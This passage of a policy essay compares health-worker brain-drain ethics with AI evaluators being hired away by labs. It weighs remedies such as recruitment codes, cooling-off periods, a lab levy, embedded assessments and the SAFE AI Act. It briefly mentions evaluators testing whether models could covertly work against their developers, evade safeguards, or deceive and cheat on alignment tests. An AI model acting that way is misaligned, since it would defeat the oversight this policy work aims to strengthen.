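In practice, Brock and Blake disagree less than the title of their book suggests, and Carens, in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, argues that they don't disagree on any important principle. Brock would let people leave even if they break a service contract, but would have the government seek compensation, much as courts pursue unpaid child support. Blake's objection to forced work doesn't apply to a debt. But Brock also defends temporary restrictions on leaving in some circumstances, which Blake rejects. Brock also thinks that withholding a degree for a year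 after a student finishes the course is compatible with the right to emigrate. For a nurse who can't work abroad without the certificate, this may have much the same effect as a ban on leaving.

### When a restriction could be justified

Oberman asks a related question about rich countries, namely whether they may refuse entry to skilled workers for the sake of the people those workers would leave behind. They may do so only if four conditions hold:

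- The worker owes help to poor people at home.
- The worker has a duty to stay, because help from abroad would not do as well and staying would not cost the worker too much.
- There is no acceptable alternative way to get the help to those people.
- The rich country has the standing to enforce the duty, which it may lack if it has neglected its own duties to the poor.

The third condition is very demanding. A rich country must first try to make up for the loss with its own money, even if the worker ought to have stayed and the expense is therefore unfair. In Oberman's example, British doctors leave for higher pay in the United States. Their departure may be selfish, but Britain should raise pay or train replacements rather than prevent them from leaving.

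The remaining cases mostly involve fairly comfortable professionals from countries too badly governed for outside aid to work. Brock's cases, which involve responsible governments, are almost the opposite. A country that meets Brock's conditions can probably use foreign money well, so on Oberman's view rich countries should send it money before they turn its doctors away.

### Three health workers

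A doctor who trained at public expense and signed a contract to serve for a year may want to leave straight after graduating. Brock would require the doctor to honor the contract or pay compensation. Blake's argument rules out forcing the doctor to work but allows for a debt. Oberman holds that a doctor who knowingly took scarce public money owes repayment, in work or in cash, even without a contract. All three positions are therefore compatible with billing the doctor. The bill should shrink with each year of service, because a doctor who has already worked in a public hospital for ten years may owe nothing.

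A doctor who paid for all of their training owes no such debt. Brock's arguments from contract and public investment don't apply here, but this doesn't prove that the doctor owes nothing, because Brock presents the conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Oberman thinks the doctor still has a duty to help the poor, as anyone with money or useful skills does. But a doctor can often meet that duty by sending money, and it gives the government no special claim to the doctor's work.

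The third is a nurse who trained at public expense and works without enough gloves in a hospital where many patients have HIV. The three largely agree on this case. Oberman argues that nobody has to endure dangerous work, severe poverty, persecution or separation from close family for their compatriots, and cites Zambian nurses who earned $299 a month when a family needed $350 for food alone. Brock says that a doctor who stayed in Syria in 2016 was a hero who went beyond basic duty. The nurse may still owe part of the cost of training, but an employer that failed to provide gloves has little standing to demand it.

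### Four questions for any remedy

The strength of a claim to repayment for training depends on how much the claimant invested in it. An employer that hired someone already trained can't charge for that training, and a public body that pays for training should set out its repayment terms before the training begins.

A nurse who emigrates earns more, and the foreign hospital gets a nurse without paying for the training. Only the nurse pays Bhagwati's tax, while a Global Skill Partnership charges the destination. If the employer gains most, it should pay most. In AI, that would favour a levy on labs over a charge on the people they hire.

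A government has a better case for restricting employers than for restricting workers, because a hospital has no human right to recruit abroad. Workers should be bound only by duties they accepted in advance, and those duties should have a time limit and an exception for unsafe conditions.

There is usually a less coercive way to keep workers, but someone has to pay for it. Ghana kept more of its young health workers by paying them more, without forbidding anyone to leave. A government that has not tried better pay, safer hospitals or more training places can't claim that compulsion is its only choice.

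## Remedies for AI evaluation, tested against the evidence

Health ministries have tried recruitment codes, compulsory service, higher pay and agreements that make the destination country pay for training. Each has a counterpart in AI. Unlike hospitals, AI evaluators also need access to the organisations that hire their staff away.

### Limits on recruitment by labs

A recruitment code could bar a lab from approaching an evaluator's staff about jobs while they are testing its models. It could also require three months' notice from anyone the lab hires from an evaluator, and require the lab to publish the number of these hires each year. These rules address the second premise, that the labs' hiring leaves evaluators with fewer or less skilled staff.

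The medical codes suggest that banning labs from approaching testers would do little on its own, because many health workers who want to leave apply for jobs themselves. AI testers need recruiters even less, since many already know people at the labs. The notice period looks more useful. AISI had the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, so losing a tester that week would have disrupted its work far more than losing one three months later. Hiring figures would be easy to publish and would provide some of the data needed to measure how many testers leave for the labs.

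In the United States, however, the labs could break the law by adopting such a code together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and companies that want to hire the same people compete for their labour. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies could still hire people who applied, so the agreements closely resembled a rule against active recruitment. All six settled with the department, and in 2015 four of them settled a lawsuit by their workers for $415 million. Since 2016 the department has treated no-poach agreements that serve no wider joint project as possible crimes.

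If the labs agreed not to hire evaluators' staff, testers would lose job offers and bargaining power with their likeliest employers, even if the labs could still hire from each other. Good motives might not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, though the society argued that the ban protected public safety. Benton sees a similar antitrust risk for AI companies that agree to restrain themselves together.

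Section 1 covers only agreements, so a lab can adopt these rules by itself, though it would lose some recruits to rivals without them. If several labs announced identical rules after a meeting, a court could infer an agreement. A law or regulation would bind every lab without requiring an agreement between them.

Informal approval from officials would not give the labs the same protection. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. Adding a hiring clause to the accord would be quick, but it could expose the companies to lawsuits.

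A contract between one lab and one evaluator is safer, because US courts can accept a hiring restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. A lab that lets in six outside assessors could promise not to hire them for a year. The clause would have to be narrow. In 2007 a California appeals court refused to enforce a clause that barred a client from hiring any of a consulting firm's employees for a year, but suggested that one limited to people who had worked for that client might be acceptable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

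### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops a tester from joining a lab for some time after evaluating its models. It mainly protects the tester's independence, since someone who can't soon take a job at the lab has less reason to please it. It may also slow resignations.

Evaluators in California can't use employment contracts to bar staff from later joining a lab. The state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 it has been illegal for an employer even to put one in a contract. METR is in Berkeley, so it can't bar its staff from leaving for OpenAI. The law also helps METR, because it stops Californian labs from using non-competes to keep their safety researchers from joining an evaluator.

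Restrictions on public officials come instead from statutes and staff regulations. Most US federal employees may join a company they dealt with as soon as they leave, but they may never represent it to the government on a specific case they handled. They must also stop working on matters that affect a company while they negotiate a job with it. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule and may not take pay, for a year after leaving, from a bank they oversaw for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. British departments can make some departing civil servants wait up to two years before taking a new job, and the European Commission can bar former staff from conflicting jobs for the same period.

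The bank examiners' rule is the best model for AI because it restricts moves to one company rather than the whole industry. In the earlier formula for a tester's job prospects, v(n − 1)g − c, a tough finding attracts other employers but deters the company under test. With five companies and an even chance that each rival sees the finding, the tester could expect 0.02 fewer job offers. If the company under test couldn't hire the tester, c would drop out and the tester could expect 0.04 more. A ban on joining any lab would also remove the reward for good work. In practice, the narrower rule would only reduce c, because a patient company can wait a year to hire the tester.

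Even a narrow rule against evaluators joining labs they have tested would heavily restrict people who test every lab. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four companies, so the rule could have left its staff with few leading labs to join. It should therefore apply only to people who led the assessment of a particular company.

Cooling-off periods can also discourage people from becoming testers. In the invented example where labs hired aggressively, evaluators gained 28 people and lost 35% of their staff each year, so their total staff settled at 80. If a cooling-off rule cut departures to 30% but deterred four recruits a year, the total would still be 24 / 0.30 = 80. Paying people during the wait would reduce this effect, but six months of a $200,000 salary would cost $100,000 per person.

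### Public pay, secondments and fixed terms

Higher pay addresses the second premise without restricting anyone. It has helped Ghana keep young health workers and helped AISI recruit testers. *AI safety depends on government capacity*, an October 2026 Federal News Network commentary, argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise.

Governments can't outbid the labs, but evaluators only need enough people who care about the work and would stay if the pay gap were smaller. Public money could narrow that gap, though it might only raise salaries for the same few people. Governments can also improve hiring at almost no cost, since a faster application process would help the EU's AI Office whatever the labs pay.

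Secondments bring in people who would never take a permanent public job. A 1970 US law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, which keep the person's post open, but not from companies. Excluding companies makes sense for evaluation, because a researcher on loan from a lab would soon return to an employer with a stake in the results. Such a person would bring recent knowledge of unreleased models and could help build tests and teach elicitation, but should not help judge their own employer or its rivals. Paul Christiano withdrew from all model evaluations at the US testing centre after joining OpenAI's foundation, which shows how much work an institute can lose to a conflict of interest.

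Fixed terms make departures predictable rather than preventing them. If everyone in a 50-person institute serves three years, about 17 people leave each year. If a newcomer needs six months to become fully useful, learning takes up a sixth of a three-year term but a tenth of a five-year term. Five years therefore seems better for people who build cyber ranges, while a shorter term could suit someone who brings a skill the institute lacks. The medical studies could not show that service schemes increased staffing overall, so an institute should try fixed terms in some posts before converting all of them.

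### A levy outside the labs' control

A levy would make each lab pay into a fund that an independent board spends on training, measurement research and evaluators' salaries. It addresses the second and third premises, because the fund could pay to replace people whom labs hire and to buy computing power. It charges the companies that gain from the hiring and leaves researchers free to move.

The sums needed are small by the industry's standards. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A 0.1% levy on labs' spending would raise $10 million for every $10 billion spent, enough to fund two such lines of work or match the US testing centre's yearly budget.

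Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's alternative, a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and labs could pay them directly, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That condition rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but it doesn't by itself remove the incentive to please a lab that can choose a gentler evaluator next time. If the fund paid evaluators and assigned them to labs, the labs would not have that leverage.

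Congress used a similar design in 2002 when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and made listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee. The Food and Drug Administration shows how a levy can go wrong. Drug companies' fees pay for much of its review work, and every five years the agency renegotiates both the fees and its review-speed targets with the industry. The law should set the rate of an AI levy, and the labs should have no seats on the board that spends the money.

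Funding can't immediately produce evaluation methods that nobody has invented. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objected that the main requirements of an OpenAI blueprint for federal regulation, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, also starts from this gap but is more hopeful. It argues that licensing private "independent verification organisations" would draw investment and talent into the science of measurement, where a few small groups now depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

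A market would probably produce more audits, but companies tend to underfund research that benefits every evaluator, whether or not they paid for it, such as new ways to measure deception. The levy should therefore fund measurement research first, and large numbers of audits once the methods improve.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Embedded assessment mainly relieves the shortage of access. It also answers the fourth premise, since an assessor can learn much of what an employee knows without depending on the company for a salary. METR has built its plans around embedded assessment. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than checks of single models at public release. A check at release comes too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

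On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed up four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this step in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but considers it well short of the pledge.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them |
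| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

An assessment's terms matter as much as its topics, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each assessor, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information.

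Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about some of the most important risks. The full findings go to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, on which Christiano sits. That helps if the committee acts on them, but a foreign regulator or a customer cannot check whether it does.

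Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Every embedded assessor should insist on making these disclosures, because they take little effort and readers can use them to see where to be suspicious.

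NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Altman said that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027. A limited pilot can reasonably come before full access, but OpenAI controls whether the second stage happens, so its promise is weaker than a legal right.

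Goodfire's role is less like an audit. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over 60 times AISI's yearly budget, and that Goodfire declined. A recruitment code that covered individual job offers would not stop a lab from buying an entire evaluator, so it would need a separate rule on takeovers.

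Embedding also takes a lot of scarce labour. Apollo's team alone will spend two person-years at one company. In early December the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. If all six companies wanted a team the size of Apollo's at once, they would need 36 experienced people, more than a third of the technical staff that AISI, METR and Apollo had between them in McAleese's count. Evaluators would then have wider access but too few staff to use it.

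### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would leave states free to pass stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

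A discussion draft followed in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

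Two rival bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Of these remedies, the SAFE AI Act does the most to secure access, because a company could not remove a government evaluator for writing an unfavourable report. It would need far more staff than the testing centre can now afford. Ten evaluators at each of six companies, on AISI's top ordinary salary, would cost about $11.7 million a year, more than the centre's entire budget. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the bill's biggest problem, because most measures would start only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin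 almost at once. The delay would, however, give the centre time to recruit and train people.

Government evaluators could also come under political pressure, as when the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing. Congress could require these evaluators to publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date. It could also keep a right of access for nonprofits, so that no single official controls everything outsiders learn.

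### Legal access, safe harbour and whistleblowers

A right of access does not require anyone to move into a lab. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

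Companies reasonably worry that wider access means more leaks of their designs. Evaluation rules should limit who gets access and what information they may take away, as the existing pilots do, without letting the company decide whether an evaluation happens. Anthropic's draft bill would grant narrower powers. Its evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. But the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only from certain causes. It is much easier for testers to show that a model is able to cause such harm than to show that the harm is imminent.

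A safe harbour helps people who have no special access. Researchers who try to get round a public model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use and risk losing their accounts or being sued. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that Congress protect research on generative AI platforms and that the government pay rewards to people who find safety flaws. Such protection would help a university group in São Paulo that can test only public models, provided that companies extended it to users abroad.

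To exclude criminals who claim to be researchers, a safe harbour can protect only people who register their project, report flaws to the company first and do no damage with what they find. Researchers can't use it to learn about an unreleased model, so it complements a right of access but can't replace it.

Whistleblower protection answers the fourth premise differently, by making lab staff more useful to outsiders. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

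The law protects staff who disclose information to certain recipients, but outside evaluators aren't among them. This gap matters after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at the company. According to ABC News, Korbak and the two colleagues dismissed with him wrote a letter urging OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party monitors inside the company. A law could help evaluators and still protect a company's designs by letting staff speak freely to evaluators who are already assessing the company and have signed its confidentiality terms. Staff who passed designs to anyone else would get no protection.

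ARI's letter leaves whistleblower protection out of its minimum and lists it among further measures that deserve attention. Whistleblower protection should rank higher, because it costs the government little and could make each hour of an evaluator's access more productive. A candid employee can save three investigators days of work by telling them which records to ask for.

### Shared evaluation for countries without an institute

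Most countries can't afford even a small team with AISI's range of skills, and the labs have little reason to negotiate with each of them separately. If twelve governments each contributed $500,000 a year, they would have $6 million, enough to employ 20 testers at AISI's top ordinary salary and cover about $2 million of other costs. A government spending its $500,000 alone could employ two or three testers at that salary and would have nothing left for computing.

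A joint institute of this kind would address the third premise for countries that have never had evaluators. It could start by testing released models in languages that the larger institutes cover poorly, then negotiate early access for the whole group, since twelve markets carry more weight with a company than one. It could also give governments confidential summaries when the full results would be dangerous to publish.

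Like the international network, a joint institute might still struggle to get unreleased models or to share tests for biological weapons. Members could begin with cyber and language tests, which are easier to share. They could also send staff to AISI for a year, though some would probably stay or move on to a lab. Having staff agree before they leave to return for a fixed time would reduce that risk, and Fulbright scholars already accept a similar condition.

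### The remedies compared

The costs and times below are rough estimates. Laws take longer if legislators disagree, and voluntary schemes can end as quickly as they began.

| Remedy | Main effect | Cost | Time needed | Who is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own recruitment rule | Fewer resignations during a test | Very low | Weeks | That lab |
| A government recruitment rule | The same at every lab, plus data on the drain | Low | A year or more | All labs |
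| Cooling-off period | Less reason to please a future employer | Pay during the wait, and some lost recruits | Months by contract, longer by law | Some testers and the lab they judged |
| Higher public pay | Keeps some senior staff | High, every year | Months | Nobody |
| Secondments and fixed terms | More recruits, but higher turnover | Low | Months | Staff who accept the terms |
| Levy on labs | More staff, computing and research | Moderate, paid by labs | A year or more | Labs |
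| Voluntary embedded assessment | Deeper access where a lab agrees | Much senior staff time | Weeks or months | Mostly evaluators, through the lab's terms |
| SAFE AI Act | Access by right, and power to block a model | High | Mostly 18 months after it takes effect | Labs |
| Safe harbour | More testing of public models | Very low | A year or more | Labs, which lose some power to punish researchers |
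| Whistleblower protection | Evaluators learn what to look for | Low | A year or more | Labs, as employers |
| Joint institute | Results for countries with no evaluator | Low for each member | Two years or more | Members, through secrecy rules |

Legal access and a levy would each achieve much less without the other. Cheap measures, such as publishing hiring figures or refused requests, are worth adopting early despite their uncertain effects because they commit nobody to a large programme.

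### How a 50-person evaluator might choose

An evaluator can't wait for Congress and has to decide how to use the money it has. A hypothetical evaluator with 50 staff and a fixed budget of $15 million a year spends $10 million on pay and $4 million on computing and other costs, which leaves $1 million to use. Ten people leave each year, and each departure loses the evaluator a full year of one person's work, counting the vacancy and the time a newcomer takes to learn. If each evaluation takes five person-years, the staff can complete (50 − 10) / 5 = 8 a year.

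The director could use the $1 million to raise everyone's pay by 10%. If this worked as it did in Ghana, departures would fall by an eighth, from 10 to 8.75 a year, and the staff could complete 8.25 evaluations. The director could instead hire five juniors at $200,000 each, including training. In the long run the institute would have 55 staff, lose 11 a year and be able to complete 8.8 evaluations. The gain would be smaller in the first year because juniors take up their colleagues' time.

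The third choice is to build a secure room, hire a lawyer and negotiate for deeper access. Suppose this persuades companies to offer three more models a year.

| Use of the $1 million (imaginary numbers) | Evaluations a year if companies now offer 6 models | Evaluations a year if companies now offer 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in reserve | 6 | 8 |
| Raise all pay by 10% | 6 | 8.25 |
| Train five juniors | 6 | 8.8 |
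| Seek deeper access | 8 | 8 |

If six models are available to evaluate, negotiating for more access would add an average of one evaluation a year, even with only a 50% chance of success, while higher pay and training would add none. If twelve are available, training would add the most evaluations. A general pay rise would match it only if departures fell from ten to six, a much stronger response to pay than Ghana's.

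The director might do better by giving the whole sum to ten senior people, at $100,000 each. If one of them left and several juniors then lacked supervision, the institute could lose three person-years of work. Preventing two such departures a year would save six person-years, compared with the four that the trainees add. But a lab could still outbid the institute for any of the ten, so the director should first ask them what would make them stay. Some may want early access to a new model, in which case the third choice would also help keep staff.
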